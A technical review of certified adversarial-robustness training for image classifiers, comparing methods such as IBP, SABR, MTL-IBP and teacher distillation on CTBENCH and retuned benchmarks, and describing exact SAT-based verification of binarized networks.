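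CTBENCH gives no time for ordinary training. If ordinary training takes half as long as IBP, as the formula implies, then at 2/255 MTL-IBP took about six times as long as ordinary training, SABR about four times and TAPS about 18 times. At 8/255, MTL-IBP took about four times as long, SABR about seven times and TAPS about six times. The formulas are only a rough guide. They imply that SABR, with eight attack steps, should take at least five times as long as IBP, but at 2/255 it took only twice as long.

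Certified training can take less time than adversarial training. At 8/255, IBP took about a sixth as long as PGD training, and MTL-IBP about a third. Much of the compute goes into the proofs. At 2/255, certifying the MTL-IBP network on 10,000 test images took 75 hours, 7.5 times as long as training it, or an average of 27 seconds per image.

### CTBENCH's design

CTBENCH's main comparison uses a single architecture, CNN7, which has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones and more than 10 million parameters. The datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Mao and colleagues tuned the settings of each robust training method and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch. They try to certify each image first with intervals, then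 with CROWN-IBP, and finally with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The choice of complete verifier makes little difference. On CIFAR-10, a second verifier, OVAL, gave a different result from the first on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255.

The comparison tests only CNN7, which is small by current standards, on images at most 64 pixels wide, and it covers only robustness to independent changes in each pixel (ℓ∞). The measured gaps may not carry over to large networks, high-resolution photographs, or changes such as rotation. Mao and colleagues left out Euclidean perturbations because interval methods handle them poorly. A Euclidean ball does not keep a simple shape as it passes through a network, and a box that encloses it is far too large.

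### Clean and certified accuracy

Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training than PGD.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.50 / – | 99.50 / – | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| PGD | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
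| EDAC | 99.58 / ≈0 | 99.51 / ≈0 | 89.18 / ≈0 | 78.95 / ≈0 | 46.79 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
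| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The entries of about zero for PGD and EDAC are based on only ten images, because Mao and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed on the first ten. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time.

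Small differences between methods are often noise. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 34.99% for IBP and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points. Clean accuracy differed much more clearly, at 48.74% for IBP and 53.72% for MTL-IBP.

MTL-IBP's large lead over SABR on Tiny ImageNet may come partly from tuning. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published value of λ for SABR, and the only other values they tried were larger ones, which strengthen the interval term. De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR on this dataset and found that it performed about as well as MTL-IBP.

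### The price of robustness and the price of provability

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard training reached a clean accuracy of 91.27% and PGD training 88.67%, so making the network robust cost 2.60 points. The best certified network reached 78.82%, so making the robustness provable cost a further 9.85 points. The same subtraction for every setting, using the certified network with the highest clean accuracy, gives:

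| Setting | Standard | Adversarial (PGD) | Best certified | Price of robustness | Further price of provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% | 0.03 points | 0.29 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 0.07 points | 0.69 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 2.60 points | 9.85 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 12.56 points | 24.43 points |
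| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 1.18 points | 10.81 points |

Provability accounts for most of the lost accuracy in every setting, including about four-fifths on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, two-thirds at 8/255 and nine-tenths on Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST at 0.1, the whole gap is only 0.32 points, but that raises errors on 10,000 test images from 50 to 82.

The extra loss does not make the networks harder to fool. At 2/255, the PGD network classified 72.41% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 67.69% for the MTL-IBP network. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 64.41%, so about 3% of images withstood the attack but were not certified. At 8/255, accuracy under attack was almost the same for PGD (35.93%) and MTL-IBP (36.02%), while EDAC reached 42.48%.

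The proofs do add certainty, because accuracy under attack can overstate robustness. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network classified correctly after an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network label the image a 2.

In an experiment in the TAPS paper, certified accuracy fell sharply while accuracy under attack barely changed. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues gradually reduced the influence of the interval loss on training. With their usual setting, accuracy under attack was 94.0%, certified accuracy was 93.6%, and verification took an average of 7 seconds per image. With no interval loss, accuracy under attack was 94.5%, but certified accuracy fell to 17.5% and verification took 817 seconds. They stopped evaluating the second network after two days, so its results cover only part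 of the test set.

The balance between clean and certified accuracy depends partly on choices made during training. Mao and colleagues tuned CTBENCH for certified accuracy and treated gains in clean accuracy as a bonus. Training with a weaker interval term would have preserved more clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues' own MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 80.11%, 1.3 points higher than that of CTBENCH's network, and a certified accuracy of 63.24%, 1.2 points lower.

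The standard baseline may also be slightly low. CTBENCH includes it for reference. On MNIST, the EDAC networks correctly classify up to eight more images in 10,000 than the baseline does, even though they were trained for robustness.

### Why the price depends on the radius and the verifier

On CIFAR-10, the price of provability is 2.5 times as high at 8/255 as at 2/255. The settings that worked best in CTBENCH suggest why:

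| Setting | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SABR: size of the small box relative to the full one (λ) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| TAPS: ReLU layers left to the attack | 5 | 1 |
| MTL-IBP: weight on the interval loss (α) | 0.01 | 0.5 |

At the larger radius, all three methods worked best when they were close to plain IBP. De Palma and colleagues observed the same pattern and noted that splitting into cases is less effective for large perturbations. At small radii, a strong verifier can prove a network robust even when its interval bounds are loose, so training hardly needs to tighten them. At large radii, training has to produce a network with tight bounds, which lowers its accuracy.

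Certifying the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with weaker verifiers shows how much depends on MN-BaB.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

A developer who could run only interval arithmetic would have to choose the IBP network, and would lose 21 points of accuracy for provability instead of 10. Better verifiers have therefore reduced the accuracy loss at small radii, but they require more computing time after training.

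### How certified networks differ inside

Certified networks have far fewer unstable neurons. Müller and colleagues counted them with interval bounds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found that 1.18% of neurons were unstable in an IBP network, 3.67% in a SABR network and 65.5% in a PGD network. The PGD figure is probably much too high, because interval bounds are very loose on such networks.

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 50 perturbed copies of each image and counting the neurons that switched, which gives a lower limit on the share of unstable neurons. At 2/255, the true share was between 0.97% and 1.26% for IBP and between 1.53% and 3.42% for MTL-IBP. On MNIST at 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many switching neurons as the EDAC network. The networks with the highest certified accuracy do not have the fewest unstable neurons, because a complete verifier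 can handle some of them by splitting into cases.

Certified training also turns many neurons off. In Müller and colleagues' measurements, unmodified images activated 26.2% of neurons in the IBP network, compared with 35.9% in the SABR network and 36.5% in the PGD network. An inactive neuron adds no width to the bounds but also contributes nothing to the prediction, so researchers had assumed that deactivation reduces accuracy. CTBENCH gives mixed evidence for this. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP deactivated more neurons than IBP and still had higher clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of the certified methods kept many neurons active, which may be one reason for the large accuracy loss there.

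Propagation tightness measures how exact interval bounds are on a network. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had values close to 0. At the larger radii there was no clear relationship, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

Different certified methods fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six certified networks succeeded on each CIFAR-10 test image and compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

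| Radius | Certified by none of the six | Expected | Certified by all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

They suggest that each image has its own level of difficulty, and that training on easy images first might help. However, the networks do not all certify the same images. At 2/255, 76.5% of the images were certified by at least one network, 12 points more than the best single network certified. A deployed system could not reach that figure just by combining the networks, because it would need a way to choose which one to trust on each image.

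### Performance on corrupted images

Mao and colleagues also tested the networks on versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with corruptions absent from the training data, such as blur, noise and altered brightness. On MNIST, certified networks generally kept more of their clean accuracy than standard networks did, except under brightness changes, where both certified and adversarial training failed. Certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges but worse on images with an added stripe. Results on CIFAR-10 were broadly similar, with gains on local changes such as blur and pixelation and weaker results on changes to the whole image, such as contrast. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images.

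These scores are ratios of corrupted accuracy to clean accuracy, which favours networks with low clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a certified network with 54% clean accuracy that kept 95% of it would classify about 52% of corrupted images correctly. A standard network with 91% clean accuracy that kept only 60% of it would classify about 55% correctly.

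## Published and retuned results since 2018

CTBENCH compares methods at one point in time. Determining whether the accuracy loss has shrunk requires comparing papers from different years, which used different training settings and verifiers.

Wong and Kolter trained networks on provable bounds in 2018, and Gowal and colleagues introduced IBP training the same year. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) collects the results that later papers reported on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Two methods from 2026, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, train a certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT.

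Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Year | Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 25.62 / 17.93 (later paper) |
| 2021 | IBP with short warm-up | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| 2022 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
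| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP in CTBENCH | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The results from 2021 onwards all use the CNN7 architecture, which reached 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet with ordinary training in CTBENCH. Relative to those baselines, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 24.4 points in 2021 to 9.7 points with CC-Dist. On Tiny ImageNet, the loss fell from 22.0 points to 4.2. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell only from 42.3 points to 36.1, and certified accuracy rose by less than a point.

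These figures may overstate the progress, because researchers kept tuning the certified networks and put less effort into tuning the ordinary network.

Results on ImageNet64, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, go back to 2018. De Palma lists a clean accuracy of 15.96% and a certified accuracy of 6.13% for the original IBP method, compared with 28.17% and 13.96% for CC-Dist.

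### A common search for the best settings

Every recent certified training method has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers tune it by different criteria. CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy, while the MTL-IBP paper tuned for the sum of the two accuracies. Most papers do not state what they tuned for. A new method can therefore appear better than an old one simply because its developers chose a different balance or tried more settings.

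Kaulen and colleagues avoided choosing a balance by comparing Pareto fronts. A Pareto front is the set of trained networks for which no other network is better on one accuracy without being worse on the other. They searched for the front of each method in four steps:

1. Train networks with ten randomly chosen combinations of settings, and measure clean accuracy and an inexpensive estimate of certified accuracy.
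2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies, with their uncertainty, for combinations not yet tried.
3. Train the combination that the model expects to improve the front most, update the model, and repeat until 100 networks have been trained.
4. Run the whole search three times from different random seeds and merge the fronts.

The search measures improvement by area on a graph of clean and certified accuracy. The area covers every pair of accuracies that at least one network on the front matches or exceeds. If the front contains one network with 70% clean and 60% certified accuracy and another with 80% and 50%, the area is 70 × 60 + 10 × 50 = 4,700. A new network with 76% and 58% would increase it to 4,748. One with 69% and 59% would add nothing, because the first network is better on both measures.

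Each method had 300 trials per benchmark, close to CTBENCH's maximum of 250. The search covered the learning rate, optimiser, length of the gradual start, weight of each loss term, and attack strength. Training could also use a radius up to twice the test radius. The search excluded networks with very low accuracy on either measure, such as those below 60% clean or 40% certified accuracy at 2/255.

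Kaulen and colleagues used only incomplete verifiers during the search because complete verification of every trial would have taken too much compute. They then grouped networks with nearly identical results and ran αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, on one network from each group, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, the incomplete verifiers ranked networks almost exactly as the complete verifier did. But for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed good networks whose robustness only a complete verifier could prove.

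In *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released the 145 networks on the final Pareto fronts, so other researchers can rerun the proofs with a different verifier.

### Retuned results

The table gives one network from each front, again with clean accuracy first.

| Method, retuned | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
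| IBP | 71.40 / 55.54 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP had higher clean and certified accuracy than SABR at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. After retuning, SABR generally had the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. SABR improved most on Tiny ImageNet, gaining 11.8 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of certified accuracy over the results in its original paper. De Palma and colleagues had already achieved much of this gain by tuning SABR in 2023.

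Results from a single network also don't show how favourable some tradeoffs are. At 2/255, the IBP front runs from 69.18% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy to 75.26% and 54.29%. A developer could therefore gain 6.1 points of clean accuracy by giving up 1.7 points of certified accuracy.

At 8/255, the methods barely differ in certified accuracy. IBP, the oldest, reaches 35.35%, and the highest on any front is 35.74%, from an MTL-IBP network with 51.87% clean accuracy. Published results suggested that MTL-IBP had 4.4 points more clean accuracy than IBP at about the same certified accuracy. But the retuned fronts include an IBP network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, 2.3 points of clean accuracy behind SABR. The older methods do best if clean accuracy matters more, and one IBP network reached 62.20% clean accuracy with 28.33% certified accuracy.

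Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled for IBP-based methods. A network built from operations with a Lipschitz bound of 1 reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, so the limit is not inherent in the task.

### Separating algorithms, tuning and verifiers

The retuned results allow a comparison of algorithms with equal tuning and the same verifier. At 2/255, SABR's published advantage over CROWN-IBP was 7.7 points in clean accuracy and 8.9 points in certified accuracy. After retuning, the advantage was 5.6 points in clean accuracy and 3.2 in certified accuracy. SABR, the newer algorithm, is still better, but nearly two-thirds of its published advantage in certified accuracy came from differences between the papers other than the algorithm.

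CROWN-IBP gained the most from tuning alone. CTBENCH had also used a complete verifier, and its CROWN-IBP network had 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy at 2/255. Retuning added 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy, compared with about 1 point and 0.1 points for CTBENCH's MTL-IBP result. The gains do not seem to come from different software, because when Kaulen and colleagues trained networks in their own code with the original papers' settings, the results were mostly close to the published ones.

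The best settings often lay outside the usual ranges. For the IBP network with 75.26% clean accuracy, the loss on unmodified images had about nine-tenths of the weight, although later IBP papers had dropped that term. The SABR network in the table for 2/255 was trained with a small box of 1.2% of the full training radius, compared with 10% in CTBENCH, and the training attack searched a region almost three times as wide as usual around each image. On Tiny ImageNet, the best MTL-IBP networks were trained with an interval loss weight of about 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, so a lower value might work better.

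Stronger verifiers raise certified accuracy mainly at small radii. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 51.35% of images, while complete verification certified 63.24%. With CROWN alone, MTL-IBP would have scored below the IBP network from 2021. At 8/255, complete verification raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

The gains from algorithms and verifiers at 2/255 cannot simply be added, because SABR and MTL-IBP depend on a complete verifier much more than IBP does.

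### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using the same test images they report results on. This inflates the reported accuracy because the best of many trials scores highest partly by chance. For a certified accuracy of 64% measured on 10,000 images, the standard error from sampling alone is about half a percentage point. Retraining with the same settings and a different random seed adds variation, with a standard deviation of up to half a point in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments.

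To test whether tuning on the test set inflates results, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images as a validation set, and looked at the test images only at the end. Tuning on the test set gave a better front for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified networks perform on new images, but they show the difference only in graphs. Some of the difference may come from training on fewer images, since a fifth were set aside.

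Their main results have the same problem, because they tuned on test images to stay comparable with earlier work. De Palma also tuned on the evaluation images. The true accuracy loss is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published figures. Tuning on test images distorts comparisons between methods less when each method gets the same number of trials, but a paper's own method has an advantage if it was tuned over hundreds of settings and the competitor's result was copied from older work.

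### Verification time and comparisons between papers

Verification took most of the compute time in the retuning study at 2/255. The 300 training trials for MTL-IBP took 237 hours, while complete verification of the ten networks selected from them took 1,311 hours. For SABR, the search took 227 hours and verification took 1,585.

Kaulen and colleagues then reduced the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. Verification time fell six- to sevenfold, to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 hours for SABR. Certified accuracies were lower, but mostly the same networks remained on the fronts. On Tiny ImageNet, keeping the same fronts required a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved verification time.

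A short time limit is therefore enough to rank networks within one study. Certified accuracies from different studies are harder to compare because the limits differ. The original MTL-IBP paper allowed 1,800 seconds per image, CTBENCH and the retuning study 1,000, and De Palma 600. Melis and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds in total, but only 400 for splitting into cases. The studies also used three different complete verifiers and processors of very different speeds, so the amount of computation would have varied even with the same time limit. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers is weak evidence that one training method is better.

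Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers design training methods for inexpensive verification, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7 network. The student has the same architecture and also trains on an interval loss, which makes proofs possible.

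In CC-Dist, the student is trained to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. For each feature, the method computes the student's value on an attacked image and its interval limits over the whole box, then takes a weighted average of the attacked value with each limit. If the attacked value is 0.5, the limits are 0 and 2, and each limit has a weight of 0.1, the averages are 0.45 and 0.65. If the teacher's value on the unmodified image is 0.6, the penalty is the square of the larger distance from that value to the averages, 0.15² = 0.0225. CC-Dist adds these penalties to the loss of CC-IBP, which closely resembles MTL-IBP and averages the attacked and interval values of the leads before computing the loss.

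De Palma trained each network six times with and without the teacher. The averages were:

| Setting | CC-IBP, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 1.76 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 1.05 / 0.16 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 2.55 / 1.16 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 | 2.21 / 0.56 |

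Retuning contributed about as much as distillation on the larger datasets. The best network of this family in the 2023 paper reached 38.71% clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Lowering the weight of the interval term raised this to 41.28%, and distillation raised it to 43.78%. On ImageNet64, retuning added 3.2 points and distillation added 2.2.

The teacher has to be robust. With an ordinarily trained teacher, clean accuracy at 2/255 barely changed, but certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the result without a teacher. A more accurate teacher with a different architecture did not help on Tiny ImageNet, although De Palma trained it for fewer epochs.

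AD-CERT imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Its loss is

The loss is (1 − α) times the difference between the teacher's probabilities on the unmodified image and the student's on the attacked image, plus α times the interval loss.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student has a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the student's score for "cat" should exceed its score for "dog" by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Ordinary adversarial training rewards a larger lead no matter how large it already is.

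Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than any earlier ReLU network they list, by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues require a difference of half a point before treating it as meaningful. The list in Melis and colleagues' paper also omits the retuned networks. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy of 30.67% without a teacher, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT, at almost the same clean accuracy. The verifiers and computing resources differed, so this does not prove that MTL-IBP is better, but it leaves little evidence that AD-CERT improves on a well-tuned older method on Tiny ImageNet.

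The comparison between the two distillation methods also depends on tuning. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with both, using the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings, CC-Dist had a certified accuracy of 59.80% at 2/255, 5.4 points below AD-CERT. But CC-Dist averaged 64.43% in De Palma's runs. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap.

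Distillation also takes more computing time. CC-Dist, including the teacher's training, took 17% longer to train than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 70% longer on Tiny ImageNet and 39% longer on ImageNet64. De Palma estimates that verification took 55% to 75% longer.

### The accuracy loss that remains

The difference in clean accuracy between teacher and student measures what provability still costs after distillation.

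| Setting | CC-Dist teacher | CC-Dist student | Loss | AD-CERT teacher | AD-CERT student | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 81.55% | 6.68 points | 88.67% | 79.21% | 9.46 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 55.13% | 23.03 points | 73.55% | 53.69% | 19.86 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 43.78% | 3.40 points | 46.78% | 40.06% | 6.72 points |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 28.17% | 12.13 points | – | – | – |

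AD-CERT's smaller loss at 8/255 reflects a less accurate teacher, since its student is also less accurate than CC-Dist's.

Adversarially trained networks can sometimes be certified on more images than CTBENCH's ten-image tests suggested. On the first 500 Tiny ImageNet test images, De Palma measured a certified accuracy of 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student. These images seem easier than average, because the student's certified accuracy on the full test set was 27.88%. Even so, the teacher's certified accuracy was close to that of the 2021 IBP network, and its accuracy on unmodified images was 21 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the teachers' certified accuracy was only 1.2% for 2/255 and zero for 8/255.

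The loss is more than three times as large on ImageNet64 as on Tiny ImageNet, although the image resolution and radius are the same. ImageNet64 has five times as many classes and almost 13 times as many training images, and De Palma used nearly the same small network for both.

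## Binarized networks checked by exact solvers

Complete verification of the most accurate certified CIFAR-10 network in CTBENCH took about half a minute per image. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) needed less than a fifth of a second per image because they trained binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Such a network is equivalent to a logical formula, which a solver can check exactly. However, their networks were much less accurate than CTBENCH's, and the binarized networks that do well on large photographs contain parts that these solvers do not handle.

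### A neuron as a counting constraint

A strictly binarized neuron multiplies each input, which is +1 or −1, by a weight of +1 or −1. It adds the products and outputs +1 if the sum is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Each product is +1 if the input matches its weight and −1 if it doesn't. With n inputs and m matches, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n, so the neuron outputs +1 when at least half of its inputs match their weights.

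*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a neuron with five inputs, one of which is a constant bias.

| | Bias | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weight | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Product | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Match? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Three of the five inputs match, so the sum is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1.

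For the solver, +1 becomes "true" and −1 becomes "false". The bias never matches, so the neuron is on exactly when at least three of four statements hold: x₁ is true, x₂ is false, x₃ is false, x₄ is true. The solver can use this constraint in both directions. If x₁ is false and x₃ is true, at most two statements can hold, so the neuron is off whatever the other inputs are. If the neuron is on and x₃ is true, the other three statements must all hold.

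Batch normalization fits into the same constraint. After training, it multiplies the sum s by a fixed number k and adds a fixed number b. For positive k, the result is at least 0 when s ≥ −b/k. Since s is a whole number, the solver can round this cutoff up without changing what the network computes. Verifiers for real-valued networks usually ignore floating-point rounding errors. Jia and Rinard showed in an earlier paper that an attacker can use those errors to fool a network that a verifier has declared robust.

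Image pixels are not binary, so Jia and Rinard round each one to a multiple of a fixed step, slightly larger than twice the largest perturbation radius. The range a perturbed pixel can cover then contains at most one rounding boundary, so the rounded pixel has at most two possible values, which one true-or-false variable can represent. On MNIST the step is 0.61, which leaves three shades of grey. Such coarse rounding also removes many perturbations before they reach the first layer, whether or not the weights are binary.

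Binarization does not make the worst case easy. Cheng and colleagues proved that verifying binarized networks is NP-complete.

### Training through a step function

The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so its slope can't tell gradient descent how to change the weights. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which treats the sign function as if it had a slope of 1 when computing gradients. Training keeps a real-valued copy of each weight but uses only its sign to compute the network's output.

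Suppose the real-valued copy of a weight is 0.03, the estimated gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The update lowers the copy to −0.02, so the binary weight flips from +1 to −1. The same update would lower a copy of 0.8 to 0.75, leaving the binary weight at +1. Repeated updates in the same direction would eventually flip it.

Most versions set the slope to zero when the real value is far from the jump. *SURGE* (2026) adapts the approximate gradient during training instead. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a binarized ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points over the previous best method.

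### EEV's solver and training method

Jia and Rinard's system, EEV, combines a modified SAT solver with training that makes networks easier for the solver to check. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It picks a value for one variable, works out the consequences, and when it reaches a contradiction, adds a rule that excludes the combination of choices that caused it. In EEV, the formula describes the network, the allowed pixel values and a wrong label, so any solution is a counterexample.

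Standard SAT solvers accept only statements joined by "or". Translating a count over n inputs with a cutoff of b into that form can add on the order of n × b variables and statements. EEV's solver, MiniSatCS, stores each count as a single constraint and keeps a running tally of how many inputs are true and how many are false. In Jia and Rinard's tests, it was on average 1.35 to about 5,100 times as fast as each of the other solvers they tried.

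The training method has three parts. The first spreads the zeros evenly across layers. Researchers usually make binarized networks sparse by setting small weights to zero, but this leaves the convolutional layers dense, and those layers reuse each weight at many positions in the image. EEV gives every weight a second trainable number, which only determines whether the weight is kept. On a small MNIST network with ordinary training, the usual method set 81% of all weights to zero but only 16% of first-layer weights. EEV's method set 84% to zero overall and 91% in the first layer. Mean solve time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and clean accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

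Larger networks also needed low cutoffs. If a neuron's output depends on whether more than three inputs are true, the solver can determine the output as soon as it finds four true inputs. EEV therefore adds a penalty to the training loss for cutoffs above five. The table shows the effect on the larger of two convolutional networks, trained to resist attacks.

| | MNIST, 0.3, no penalty | MNIST, 0.3, penalty | CIFAR-10, 8/255, no penalty | CIFAR-10, 8/255, penalty |
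|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cutoff | 148.3 | 2.7 | 123.8 | 2.1 |
| Mean solve time | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 206 s | 0.009 s |
| Clean accuracy | 98.88% | 96.26% | 53.91% | 35.17% |
| Accuracy under attack | 89.23% | 87.82% | 15.32% | 24.69% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by almost 19 points. Part of this drop is a tradeoff for robustness, since accuracy under attack rose by 9 points. When Jia and Rinard trained the same architecture without attacks, a penalty lowered clean accuracy by only 4.3 points, from 67.46% to 63.18%.

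The remaining part changes the approximate gradient, which the PGD attacks in adversarial training also have to use. With the usual approximation, attacks missed many counterexamples that the solver then found. EEV uses a slope of 1 − tanh²(αr) for a neuron with real-valued input r, and chooses α to make the attack succeed as often as possible. In the last ten epochs, training also uses counterexamples from the solver for images on which the attack fails.

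| Gradient estimate, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 1 near zero, 0 elsewhere | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| tanh slope | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| tanh slope with adjusted α | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adjusted α plus solver's counterexamples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

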